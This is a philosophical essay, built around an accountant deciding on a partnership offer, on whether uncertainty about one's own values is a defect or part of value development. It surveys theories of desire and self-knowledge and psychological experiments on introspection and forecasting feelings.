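# Not Knowing What We Want: Whether Uncertainty About Our Own Values Is a Defect or Part of How Values Develop

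## What it means not to know what you want

People are often unsure what they want. They spend years getting something and then find that they don't care about it, and much of what they care about at fifty meant nothing to them at twenty. Some philosophers regard this uncertainty as a shortcoming, in which the person either fails to see something about herself or lacks something that a rational agent would have. Others regard it as an ordinary part of how a thinking creature comes to have values. The disagreement extends to economics and decision theory, where most models assume that people already know how they rank their options, and to recent work on machines meant to act on what people value.

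Take Ana, an accountant who has two weeks to answer her firm's offer of a partnership. She knows the pay, the hours and how much she would have to invest in the firm, and she cannot think of any other fact about the job that would help her decide. She tells her sister that she does not know whether she wants the partnership. What she says could be true in at least four ways.

### Four readings of Ana's case

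Ana may already want to refuse and not have noticed. She felt lighter on the morning the senior partner postponed their meeting, and she has twice left the contract at the office. If she does want to refuse, she has a *hidden value*, something she cares about without knowing it, perhaps her free evenings. In *What Do You Really Want?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Quassim Cassam borrows a similar case from Proust. Marcel assumes that he no longer loves Albertine. Then he hears that she has gone, and he works out from his anguish that he still loves her. He had been wrong about his feelings, and they did not have to change for him to find out.

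Or Ana may have no ranking to notice. She cares about earning well, about her time and about doing careful work, but she has never had to trade these against one another, and there may not yet be any fact about how she would. That is an *unsettled value*. *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, by Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues, defines something close to this. On its definition, a person is uncertain about her values at a given time if she holds several and cannot decide how they rank or how far apart they lie. Ana fits this definition, but she would also fit it if she had a hidden value, since "cannot decide" describes how things look to her. Hermerén and colleagues count poor self-knowledge among the causes of value uncertainty. They also discuss comparisons, such as a cup of coffee against a stem-cell transplant, where they wonder whether a complete ordering exists.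 Ana probably cannot tell from the inside whether her value is hidden or unsettled.

The job may also change what Ana wants, which makes hers a case of *changing value*. She might know that today she would rather stay where she is, and still have no idea what she will want after five years as a partner. Hermerén and colleagues call such a change over time value instability, and they add a more troublesome form in which the person cannot easily predict the change. *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (March, 1978) describes every rational choice as resting on two guesses, one about consequences and one about the chooser's own future preferences. Ana's spreadsheet helps her guess the consequences, but it is little help in guessing what she will care about at fifty.

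Finally, Ana may know that she wants the partnership but be unsure whether it is worth wanting. This is *evaluative doubt*, and it depends on the gap between wanting something and having good reason to want it. Cassam gives the example of a man who wants a gin and tonic even though he has good reason not to, because his doctor has told him to cut down on drink. Unlike him, Ana doesn't know whether she has good reason to want what she wants.

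Suppose a friend could read Ana's present mind without error. If Ana has a hidden value, the friend can tell her what it is. If her values are unsettled, the friend will find no answer to report. If the job is going to change her, the friend's report will be true but may be out of date by the time it matters. If she is in evaluative doubt, the friend will tell her nothing she didn't already know.

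Real cases combine these kinds of uncertainty. In the hardest case that Hermerén and colleagues discuss, a three-year-old's cancer has come back after a transplant, and her parents and doctors must decide whether to put her through more treatment. What seems right to them may change from day to day, or even hour to hour, although they have learned nothing new. They may be unsure of their values on any given day and also unable to predict what they will value tomorrow.

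### Desire, value, preference and final end

A *desire* is a state of wanting something, whether or not the person notices it or approves of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically go and make some. The thought of tea pleases her and keeps coming back, and tea seems good to her. Philosophers have built rival theories by treating one of these effects as what wanting is. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be ready to act to get it. On others, it is to be pleased by the prospect, to have the thing seem good, or to have one's attention drawn to it. Yet another theory identifies a desire with whatever drives a certain kind of unconscious learning from reward.

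For tea, the choice of theory hardly matters, because all the signs of wanting appear together. With Ana they may not. Suppose she has worked late for nine years to get this offer and would keep doing whatever it took, but the thought of being a partner gives her no pleasure. Someone who holds the action-based theory will say she wants the partnership, while someone who holds the pleasure-based theory will be inclined to say she doesn't. So part of what Ana calls not knowing what she wants could be doubt about which of these signs to count as wanting.

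A person's *values* are the things she cares about and stands by on reflection. Many desires are also values, but a smoker's craving for a cigarette is not one if he sides with his health when he thinks it over.

A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another. A person can prefer one option without wanting either, as when a man with a toothache prefers going to the dentist to another night of pain. Preferences also differ in strength. Somebody might slightly prefer coffee to tea and much prefer both to wine.

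A *final end* is something a person pursues for its own sake and not only as a means. Walking to catch a bus is a means, while for some people a Sunday walk is a final end. Fehige (2001) points out in *Instrumentalism* that a final end need not be anyone's enjoyment. A person can want flowers to grow on his grave, knowing he will not be there to see them.

Writers in this field do not always distinguish the four. Fehige treats "desire", "value" and "prefer" as roughly synonymous. This is harmless for his purposes, but it makes Ana's evaluative doubt hard to state, because she doubts whether something she desires is worth valuing.

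### The agent as beliefs plus a ranking

The idea that Ana has something wrong with her rests on a picture of what a rational agent is. One speaker in *'Theories of Values' and 'Theories of Agents'*, a published dialogue, describes this agent as made up of beliefs and preferences. Its beliefs are probabilities that change with evidence. Its preferences rank the ways the world might turn out, and evidence mostly leaves them unchanged. A rational agent will even protect its preferences, since most changes in what it wants would make it less likely to get what it wants now. If Ana ranks free evenings above status and later reverses that ranking, she will give up her evenings, which is a loss by her present ranking. The speaker allows for exceptions, such as two agents with conflicting aims who each compromise to avoid a ruinous fight.

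The division is old. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that a belief can be false because it represents the world, whereas a passion represents nothing and so cannot conflict with truth. He concludes that a passion can be called unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief about what exists or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. A man who longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste delicious will stop once he is convinced that it won't. Without a mistake of this kind, on his view, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. Hume calls reason the "slave of the passions" in the course of this argument.

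Hume writes that some desires are so calm that people know them more by their effects than by any feeling, and readily mistake them for conclusions of reason. Ana could therefore have a hidden value on Hume's account too.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the ranking its mathematical form in the 1940s. Their theorem concerns preferences among lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It places four conditions on those preferences:

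- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if we can assign a number *u*(*x*) to each outcome *x* so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value, *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …, where *p*₁ is the probability of *x*₁, and so on.

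One of Ana's colleagues has no doubts about what he wants, so we can assign numbers to his preferences. He ranks partnership above his present post and his present post above dismissal. We set *u* at 1 for partnership and 0 for dismissal. If he is indifferent between keeping his post for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of partnership and a 30% chance of dismissal, then his post has a value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.7. We can't begin this procedure with Ana, because she cannot say whether partnership or her present post ranks first. She doesn't seem to be indifferent either, since a small signing bonus doesn't settle the choice for her, as it would for someone who was indifferent.

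The theorem applies only to agents who meet the four conditions, and it does not explain where their rankings come from or whether they can report them. Economists have often been content to leave those questions open. Knight (1967), in *Laissez Faire*, describes economic science as instrumental, taking people's ends as "given" and leaving the judgment of those ends to disciplines such as ethics and aesthetics. This division of labour among scholars does not imply that people's ends are fixed or that anyone knows what they are.

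*Instrumentalism* presents Fehige's modern version of the view that practical reasoning, which people use to decide what to do, only finds means to ends that reasoning did not supply. Philosophers who believe that people can reason about ends themselves reject this view. Fehige begins with a test for whether something matters to a person. She desires it if she would be pleased on representing it to herself fully and vividly. He adds that she should be sober, awake and calm, and that what counts is whether she would be happier imagining the thing than imagining its absence. On this view, reason gives no grounds for favouring one person's desire to collect stamps over another's desire to collect coins. People can have reason to drop a desire, such as a smoker's for cigarettes, but only because dropping it would leave more of their desires fulfilled.

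On this account, finding out one's ends can be hard work, and a person can get the answer wrong. Ana might imagine an ordinary Tuesday as a partner, then an ordinary Tuesday without the promotion. If the partnership stops appealing to her, Fehige would say that she has discovered she never wanted it, and that imagining it revealed her desires without changing them. He asks what wanting a thing could have amounted to if a proper look at it is enough to end the wanting. For Fehige, then, much of what looks like an unsettled value is a hidden one. Perhaps this does not cover every case. If the partnership pleases Ana when she imagines it on a Friday and depresses her on a Sunday, and she is equally sober and calm both times, somebody has to decide which evening counts. Fehige himself says that borderline cases of this general sort call for "legislation".

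### The defect view and the development view

The belief-and-ranking picture makes Ana's uncertainty look like a shortcoming. Either she has a ranking and doesn't know what it is, or she has none and so lacks one of the two parts that make up a rational agent. The *defect view* makes the general claim that uncertainty about one's own values is always a shortcoming and that, leaving aside the burden of removing it, a person is better off as an agent without it. An instrumentalist need not accept this, since someone can hold that reason never supplies ends and still see nothing wrong with having few ends or vague ones.

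The *development view* holds that at least some of this uncertainty is part of how a reasoning agent forms and improves her values, so that an agent who had never been through it would be missing something. This is a stronger claim than that people are usually unsure before they are sure. Early uncertainty might contribute nothing to the values that follow, just as being unable to read doesn't help a child learn to read. The view also goes further than a point made by Hermerén and colleagues, that people who feel certain of their values in a hard case, such as the treatment of a very premature baby, may make mistakes that doubt would have prevented. Doubt might prevent such mistakes without helping anyone form their values.

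Frank Knight, an economist who wanted his field to take ends as given, held something close to the development view about people. In *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, Knight (1922) writes that it is the "essential nature" of wants to change and grow. In another passage, quoted by Econlib (2013), he calls life "an exploration in the field of values" and says that people strive to find their real wants more than to get what they want. These remarks are in some tension, because wants that grow may be new, while "real wants" that somebody finds were presumably there already. One speaker in the dialogue on agents gives a more recent reason to think the standard picture is incomplete, which is that people keep meeting things they have no attitude towards yet, even as adults.

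Suppose someone offers Ana a pill that will give her a complete and consistent ranking of her options overnight. Someone who thinks uncertainty about our values is a defect would have no objection in principle to her taking it, but someone who thinks it is part of how values develop would want to know where the ranking comes from.

If Ana has a hidden value and the pill only reveals it, it is hard to see why anyone would object. The defect view is most natural in this kind of case, where not knowing a value plays no part in forming it. Marcel's ignorance of his love for Albertine, for example, did nothing to make him love her. If Ana's values are unsettled, the pill has to create an answer, and the objection that she should have reached it herself begins to have some force. The defect view still has some appeal even then, because she must reply within two weeks and has no ranking on which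 to base her reply.

Cases where a person's values change are harder to classify. Ana's ignorance of what she will want in five years is in one way like her ignorance of future interest rates, which few people would call a flaw in her. A defender of the development view will add that she may come to see something good in running a firm that she can't see yet. But she may also just get used to the hours, and she can't tell which has happened just from the fact that her wants changed.

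Evaluative doubt fits the belief-and-ranking picture worst, because Ana has a ranking and knows what it is. Someone who follows Hume will look for a false belief or a rival passion behind her doubt. Fehige would also allow for a desire not to have the desire. Ana may answer that she has looked for all of these and is asking whether prestige is worth a working life. A defender of the defect view then has to explain the question away or treat it as another confusion for her to clear up. A defender of the development view can accept the question as she asks it, but has to say what would count as an answer.

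## How people know their own desires

Ana cannot tell whether she wants the partnership, but she can tell, without having to work it out, that she wants a coffee. Philosophers have tried to explain how she knows this. Their answers bear on the partnership because the method she uses with coffee may not work for a career, or may work only if she uses it more carefully.

In *Knowing What I Want*, the philosopher Alex Byrne distinguishes two advantages that people seem to have in knowing their own minds. Jim, an office worker, can tell that he wants tea while sitting in his cubicle, but he has to ask or watch his colleague Pam to find out whether she wants coffee. Byrne calls this first advantage *peculiar access*, a way of finding out that works only on oneself. Jim is also less likely to be wrong about his own desire than about Pam's, which Byrne calls *privileged access*. A person can have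 the first advantage without much of the second. For example, someone may be able to detect his own anxiety in a way nobody else can and still be a poor judge of it. Byrne allows that Jim is reliable about wanting tea, but that his word would be more open to question if he said he wanted to run the company.

### Looking at the option

Byrne's account of how Jim does it starts from the philosopher Gareth Evans's remark about belief. A person asked "Do you think there will be a third world war?" thinks about the state of the world, and if she concludes that war is coming, she can report that she believes it. This is *transparency*, the idea that we learn our own attitudes by considering the world and not by looking inward. Byrne writes it as a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. The rule is reliable even though nobody believes everything that is true, because a person can apply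 it only if she takes *p* to be true, and taking *p* to be true is believing it. She will therefore be right about her belief even if she is wrong about the war. The method works only on oneself, because Jim's taking *p* to be true does not show that Pam believes it.

For desire, Byrne asks a different question about the world, which is whether doing something is a *desirable* option. If it is, his rule is that you should believe you want to do it. An option is desirable, in his sense, if it has the qualities that make people want things, such as being pleasant or excellent. He rejects the simpler rule of asking which option is best, because people can want an option that isn't the best, or not want the one that is. Suppose a friend offers him sushi across town or Indian food across the street. After considering the cooking, the décor and the journey, he might decide that the Indian food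 is best and still want the sushi too. Or he might dislike both cuisines and the friend, and be going only because the friend would otherwise refuse to publish his poems. The Indian restaurant is then the best option, but he doesn't want to go. The desirability rule can also mislead, but Byrne thinks it is reliable enough, because people mostly want what they take to be desirable. Following it requires no special inner sense, only the ability to weigh up options, which people must have anyway.

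Byrne argues that people seldom count their own wanting as a point in an option's favour. This is a reply to the worry that the account is circular because people judge a thing desirable by first checking whether they want it. Someone deciding whether to join a discussion, for example, thinks about whether the others will applaud him or whether he will embarrass himself, not about whether he wants to join.

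Ana has already done roughly what Byrne describes. The partnership has good pay and standing, so by his rule she wants it. Her present job leaves her evenings free, so by the same rule she wants to keep it. Both conclusions may well be true, but they don't help her decide, because she needs to know which job she *prefers*. Byrne says he is explaining how people know their desires and is leaving preference aside. Ana could extend his rule by asking which job is more desirable, but she is already stuck on that question.

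Lauren Ashwell, in *Knowing Our Desires*, raises the more basic objection that what people want can differ from what they judge to be good. People lie on the couch judging that exercise would be valuable and knowing that they don't want any. They also know that they want another drink while judging it a bad idea. Byrne can account for the drink if "desirable" means only that a thing is good in some respect. Ashwell answers that the rule then yields far too many desires. Burning the family photographs on a cold night would be good in some respect, but she knows that she has no desire to do it. Byrne could insist that an option must be desirable on the whole, which rules out the photographs, but then the rule no longer accounts for the extra drink.

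He does have an answer for the case of a man who lies on the couch in low spirits, knowing that a bicycle ride would cheer him up. The man believes that he intends to stay where he is, though he sees no reason to stay. He would presumably get up if he wanted to ride, so he doesn't conclude that he wants to. This seems right about him, but it helps only people who have already formed an intention, and Ana hasn't.

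Ashwell proposes instead that people learn what they want from how good a thing looks to them, whatever they have judged about it. A chocolate cake looks tasty as well as brown. A dentist may convince a patient that flossing is worthwhile without making it look attractive, and a third glass of wine may look attractive to someone who is sure it would be a mistake. Ana's parents and colleagues have told her for years that partnership is a fine thing, and she believes them. But she could picture the job itself and notice whether it looks attractive to her. If it doesn't, she may have been mistaking their good opinion of the job for a desire of her own.

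Ashwell finds two faults in the repair. First, people can like something without being motivated to get it, and an attractive appearance seems a better guide to liking than to wanting. Second, children talk about different people wanting different things from about age two and a half, some time before they contrast other people's beliefs with their own. If desirability looked to them like a property of the cake, they ought to assume that everyone wants cake. A child might still learn early, though, that a thing can look good to her and not to her brother. Ashwell concludes that to know our desires, we have to look at the thing while keeping "one eye on ourselves". She still thinks appearances are the best hope for anyone who wants a purely outward-looking method, and *Projection, Desire and Transparency* recommends them for that purpose.

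Other attempts at such a method run into a similar difficulty. In *Transparent Desires and the Uniformity of Self-Knowledge*, Cortés Bau (2024) examines three, including Byrne's, and argues that none succeeds for desires in general. In Jordi Fernández's version, a traveller knows that she wants to catch the bus because she knows that she wants to get to the airport and believes that the bus goes there. That may be how she knows, but she has consulted a fact about her own mind as well as facts about the bus.

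### Making up one's mind, or noticing how things seem

Richard Moran's version of transparency gives the person a more active part. According to Lawlor's reconstruction in *Knowing What One Wants* (2009), a rational person who asks what she wants treats this as the question of what *to* want. She weighs the reasons, makes up her mind, and knows the resulting desire because she has just formed or re-formed it. Whether a judgment can create a desire in this way is disputed. Moran accepts that people can also learn of their desires by other means. For example, a therapist might convince a patient that she wants revenge. But if the patient sees no reason for revenge, she knows this desire much as she would know a stranger's, and Moran does not count this as ordinary self-knowledge.

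Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, asks what Moran's deliberating person is deliberating about. If she asks whether the thing is *good*, her answer will often fail to match her desire. People decide that they ought to cycle to work but still want to drive, and Moran concedes that someone can want a thing precisely because it is trivial and disgusting. If she asks instead whether the thing is *attractive to her*, her answer will match her desire much better, but she must already know a good deal about what she wants in order to answer. Moran's example is a person who wants to change jobs. To decide whether a job is attractive, she has to know how much she cares about each of its features. Ana would have to know how much she wants her free evenings, which is what she hoped to learn by deliberating.

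Webber draws on Jean-Paul Sartre, as Moran does, to explain this earlier knowledge. Sartre held that we usually experience our desires in the way things look and sound, rather than as forces inside us. Someone who wants to be at work on time hears the alarm clock as a demand to get up, not just as a noise. A person finds out what she wants by shifting her attention from the thing to how it seems to her. Webber suggests that someone thinking of changing jobs should ask whether her present commute seems arduous and whether a day with her colleagues seems inviting. This is close to Ashwell's repair, although Webber does not share her worry that a felt pull towards something requires looking inward.

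Webber uses Daniel, a character in Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*, to show what can go wrong when someone ignores such appearances. Daniel decides to drown his cats in the Seine to prove that he isn't sentimental, but at the water's edge he finds that he can't. Webber blames him for relying on the kind of evidence an observer could have, when he could have noticed the appeal his cats had for him. Perhaps he could have, but the appeal may have become plain only when he was about to lose them, in which case no amount of attention at home would have been enough.

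Ana has a similar problem. "Becoming a partner" seems grand to her and "checking other people's accounts on a Thursday night" seems dreary, although the same job includes both. She can attend carefully to both reactions and still not know which to go by.

### Inferring a desire from its traces

Krista Lawlor thinks that people sometimes work out what they want from evidence, much as a detective would. Her example is Katherine, who is standing by her small son's crib when she hears the words "have another" in her head. The words startle her, and she can't tell whether they are an instruction, a question, or the end of a deliberation she hadn't noticed.

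She begins to pay attention. Putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, but if she has felt wistful about him for months, a little more wistfulness won't settle much. When an acquaintance announces a pregnancy, she feels something that might be envy. So she tries saying to herself, "I want another child." The sentence may bring a feeling of ease, or it may strike her as not quite right.

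She then questions herself more actively, asking why she keeps thinking about this and replaying the scenes that come to her. She might notice that the imagined child is always like the one she has, and that she also daydreams about stopping him from growing up. In that case, a desire to have *him* all over again explains the daydreams better than a desire for another child. She can also test an answer by living with it for a while, for instance by keeping the baby clothes.

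Lawlor gives two signs of a correct answer. The desire Katherine ascribes to herself should explain why these images fill her mind, and the images should change once she accepts that she has it. She stops asking whether she wants a child and starts wondering how they would manage, with hope or excitement she did not feel before. Neither sign is conclusive, because some people will settle into any answer that ends the question.

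Katherine's inference is about what is causing her to think of newborns, not whether it would be reasonable to want a second child. Lawlor uses this difference against Moran. A person can find out that she wants something and then decide against it, so "what do I want?" and "what should I want?" must be separate questions, and she can answer the first without endorsing the desire. This leaves room for evaluative doubt. If Moran's question, the second, replaced the first, it would be hard to describe someone who knows that she wants prestige and is still asking whether it is worth wanting.

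Ana's own clues are that she felt relieved when the meeting was postponed and that she keeps leaving the contract at the office. A wish to refuse would explain both, but so would a dread of difficult conversations or a wish for more time. She also has to account for nine years of working late, which a wish to refuse does not obviously explain. Under Lawlor's procedure, she would tell herself for a few days that she is going to turn the offer down. The answer has begun to stick if she starts looking up evening classes, but not if she catches herself composing her first speech to the staff.

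Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, objects that inference gives a person the wrong relation to her desire. In his example, Issa is hungry and asks her roommate Rudy what to eat. Rudy tells her she wants ice cream, because whenever Issa has asked before, ice cream has made her happy and everything else has been a mistake. Issa may well know by now that she wants ice cream, but when she goes to the freezer she is acting on Rudy's advice. On another night she wakes up craving ice cream and goes to the kitchen. Marcus thinks she knows her desire from inside only in this second case. She takes pleasure in imagining the ice cream, and on his account this pleasurable imagining is the desire itself, not evidence for it. He is discussing only desires connected with enjoyment, though he includes the choice of a career among them.

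The two accounts conflict less than Marcus suggests. He agrees that Lawlor's procedure can lead a person back to the inside of a desire, and compares it to a ladder she no longer needs once she has climbed it. Lawlor does not claim that inference is the only way to know what one wants, and in her account of a successful search, Katherine ends up looking forward to the child. Marcus's point is still a useful warning for Ana. If she concludes "I must want to refuse" and the thought of refusing doesn't move her, she may be right, but she has no more motive to refuse than if her sister had told her what she wanted.

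### From a gin and tonic to a career

Quassim Cassam applies Katherine's method to ordering a drink. In his essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, he distinguishes mundane self-knowledge, such as knowing that one wants a gin and tonic, from *substantial* self-knowledge, which includes knowledge of one's character, values, complex emotions and fundamental desires. Substantial self-knowledge plainly depends on evidence, and Cassam argues that the mundane kind does too. When the waiter asks, the diner pictures a gin and tonic or remembers last night's, and the feelings this produces are his evidence. He infers what he wants so quickly that he hardly notices doing it. His reliance on evidence would explain why he can be wrong even about a drink, and realise when it arrives that he didn't want it.

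Lawlor is more cautious about simple desires. She finds it plausible that a person can know without inference that she wants a headache to stop. It is hard to see how introspection could settle this, since an unnoticed inference would feel the same as no inference. But Cassam's main point, that mundane and substantial self-knowledge differ only in degree, does not depend on it. The degree may depend on how much relevant experience a person has and how soon she can test her prediction. Ana has drunk thousands of coffees, so when she imagines the next one she is mostly remembering, and she will find out within ten minutes whether she was right. She has never been a partner in anything, so she has no such memories to draw on when she imagines partnership. Marcus observes that people often don't know what they want because they lack the experience to imagine it, as when someone better suited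 to poetry goes into philosophy. He does not think this need be pathological.

A desire can be important and still easy to know. A father whose daughter is in surgery knows at once that he wants her to live. Yet Lawlor points out that people can be quite unsure whether they want to go for a run or buy a pair of shoes. People easily recognize bodily needs, familiar pleasures, and outcomes they want without reservation. They have more trouble when the option is unfamiliar, when it has both attractions and drawbacks, or when they have to say which of two things they want more. All three are true of Ana's partnership.

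### Opacity and authority

Ana's view of herself may add to the difficulty. In *Self-Opacity, Human Agency, and Ethics*, Francey Russell (2017) argues that people are *self-opaque*, meaning that they fail to understand their own actions, reasons, attitudes and motives, and not just by accident. Sometimes a person resists knowing something because it would upset her picture of herself. Sometimes no one could see it while deciding what to do. Russell thinks this happens because we are animals who form attachments to norms and values that reflection cannot fully recover, and because we depend on other people. She grants that we often know what we are doing and why in simple cases, and limits her claim to complicated situations in which a person's values and idea of herself are at stake.

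Russell distinguishes self-opacity from self-deception. A mother who won't admit that her daughter has an eating disorder is deceiving herself about one thing, and it is clear what it would take for her to stop, but it isn't clear in the same way what it would take to understand oneself completely. Russell's main illustration is Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage*, in which a husband confidently lists his merits for an interviewer and his wife hardly knows what to say. Years later she reads him a diary entry in which she admits that she doesn't know who she is, and looks up to find him asleep. Russell thinks that both have grown by the end, when they are less sure of themselves. If she is right, some self-opacity is good for people. That claim needs its own defence, because self-opacity could be universal and still be regrettable.

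Many philosophers resist this picture because they think it undermines *first-person authority*, the special standing of people's own word about what they think and want. As Russell sets out their case in *Opacity*, if people generally don't know their own minds, it seems that we should stop taking their word and start managing them, as a psychiatrist might manage a patient. Victoria McGeer worries that a person who took this attitude to herself might lose the sense that her experiences belong to one coherent character. For these philosophers, Ana has authority because she is the one who must make up her mind and answer for the result, not because she knows her mind better than others do.

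Russell replies that people do not have to choose between trusting themselves and studying themselves from the outside. Social psychologists have drawn sceptical conclusions from experiments on introspection, but a person can also notice from within that there is more to her than she can see. Russell quotes D. H. Lawrence, who pictured his known self as a small clearing in a dark forest and thought he needed courage to let strange things come out of the trees.

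The disagreement may come partly from different meanings of "authority". Cortés Bau defines it as the claim that others cannot reasonably dispute what a person says about her own state of mind. Ana doesn't have that kind of authority, because if she announced that she had always longed to be a partner, her sister could reasonably doubt it. But nobody else is directly aware of how the job seems to Ana, which is the authority that Webber defends, and nobody else can make up her mind for her. She can have both of these advantages and still be opaque to herself in Russell's sense. Even if she never understands herself completely, she may still find out whether she wants this job.

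### Failing to find an answer

Ana's values may be settled even though she has looked for an answer and found none, because every method described here can fail when there is an answer to find. She may have mistaken other people's praise of the job for its appeal to her, or she may have attributed her relief to the wrong cause.

The accounts also disagree about what it would mean for Ana not to know whether she wants the partnership. On Moran's view, if she doesn't know in the ordinary way, she has not made up her mind, and the matter is to that extent unsettled. On Lawlor's view, she may have a desire that she has not yet identified. Katherine feels that there is a fact about whether she wants another child, and Lawlor takes that feeling seriously as a description of what the search is like, although the feeling could be mistaken. Marcus puts part of the answer outside Ana's present mind,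 because he thinks she really wants the partnership only if having it would give her the pleasure she anticipates. Even a friend who could read her thoughts without error might therefore be unable to tell her whether she wants it. Marcus notes in the case of food that people sometimes begin to want a thing only once it is in front of them, but he sets this complication aside. If Ana came to enjoy being a partner after three years, it would be hard to say whether she had wanted it all along.

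Even perfect access to her own desires would not guarantee that Ana could decide, since she might want both the partnership and her evenings without ranking one above the other. Her inability to report a preference is not enough to show that it is unsettled. It would be some evidence if she tried out each answer for a week, in good health and with no new information, and kept alternating between relief and regret. Finding that she had been mistaken about what she wanted, as Marcel was about Albertine, would be much weaker evidence, because she could only be mistaken if there were already a fact about what she wanted.

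## What experiments show about self-knowledge and stable preferences

Ana cannot rerun the morning of the postponed meeting to find out what made her feel lighter, but psychologists can run a similar test on groups of people. They change one detail of a choice for some participants, see whether it affects what those participants choose, and then ask them why they chose it. They can also ask the same person the same question again a few days later.

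### Why people think they chose

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people favoured the one on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it. The researchers found a similar position effect when 378 people chose among four different nightgowns.

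Nisbett and Wilson also report a more controlled experiment, in which women read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. A separate group of outsiders, who never saw the file, guessed what effect such details would have. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' accounts matched the real effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate, at 0.98. For ratings of how much the readers liked the applicant, the correlation between their accounts and the real effects was −0.31, and the outsiders were again about as accurate.

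Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain a choice by thinking of a plausible cause, as an outsider would, rather than by looking back at how they made it. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only be reporting why people generally enjoy parties, after checking that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people may often have been right that something else mattered more. Other psychologists reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have tested people on the wrong thing, because introspection is about the process of deciding, not what caused it. A shopper might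 know that she compared the fabrics and thought the last pair was the finest, without knowing that its position made it seem so.

The stocking finding is mainly a problem for the detective work that Lawlor recommends. If Ana decides that she felt relieved because she values her evenings, she may have chosen that explanation because it is what people usually say about overworked accountants. The finding is not evidence of hidden values, since presumably nobody secretly cares about having the pair on the right. It isn't good evidence of unsettled values either, since someone may know exactly what she wants from stockings and still have to pick one of four identical pairs.

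### When people can say what moved them

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested how well people knew which considerations they had used in their choices. In three of the five studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, which for the homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much each attribute had mattered in their choices.

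To check these reports, the researchers estimated the weights from people's choices. Suppose a person gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.8 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is worth 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.1, or 0.62, to her. One that scores 0.5 for size and 1 for its kitchen is worth 0.575, so she chooses the first. A computer can find the weights that best explain 100 such choices. Only about 40% of participants chose this way. The rest used shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute, and the researchers allowed for three of these. Earlier studies assumed that everyone added up weighted scores, so they probably misjudged how much people knew about their own choices.

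The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. Some participants had used only one attribute, so they just had to name it. Without them, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were worse at describing their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

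The researchers then repeated the 1977 comparison with outsiders. They showed new participants all of one person's choices and paid them according to how accurately they inferred that person's weights. The people who had made the choices still did better, although they weren't paid for accuracy. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed this test, saying that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. The result would have surprised most specialists. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, the average answer was 0.44.

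The two sets of findings are compatible. The shoppers failed to report an influence they would not have counted as a reason, while the people choosing homes reported on considerations printed in front of them. Morris and colleagues had also told their participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The researchers acknowledge that people may be less aware of what sways them when the attributes aren't listed in a table, and that some of the advantage over outsiders could come from private knowledge, such as memories of earlier choices, rather than introspection.

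These results count against the idea that people's values are mostly hidden from them, but they do not show that the values were settled before the experiment. A participant who had never thought about traffic might have decided at the tenth pair of homes to avoid it, done so for the other ninety, and then correctly reported how much weight they had given it. Ana might do well on the same test with a hundred imaginary jobs, but neither she nor the researchers could tell from her score whether she had discovered her priorities or adopted them during the test.

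### Predicting how one will feel

Ana could know what matters to her today and still be wrong about how partnership would feel. Psychologists call predictions about future feelings *affective forecasts*, and much of the research comes from Daniel Gilbert and from Timothy Wilson, co-author of the stocking study. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel, Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after their university granted or refused them tenure (a permanent post). The professors expected the decision to make a large difference for several years. Yet academics who had been refused tenure in the previous five years were not much less happy than those who had received it. The comparison is imperfect because the predictions and the outcomes came from different people.

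In *Location, Location, Location* (2003), Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert followed students whose university assigned them to halls of residence at random. The students expected to be much happier in a desirable hall than in an undesirable one, but the happiness they reported after moving in depended very little on their hall. When predicting their happiness, they had focused on the buildings and locations, which differed a good deal, and neglected social life, which differed much less.

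Some of the error may come from how researchers word their questions. Levine, Lench, Kaplan and Safer argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that people often predict how they will feel *about* an event, but researchers later ask how they feel *in general*. They found that people were much more accurate when both questions were about the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied that people also overestimate their reactions in studies without this ambiguity. The difference between feelings about an event and feelings in general matters for Ana, who may be right that she would feel proud whenever she thought about being a partner, but not realise how seldom she would think about it.

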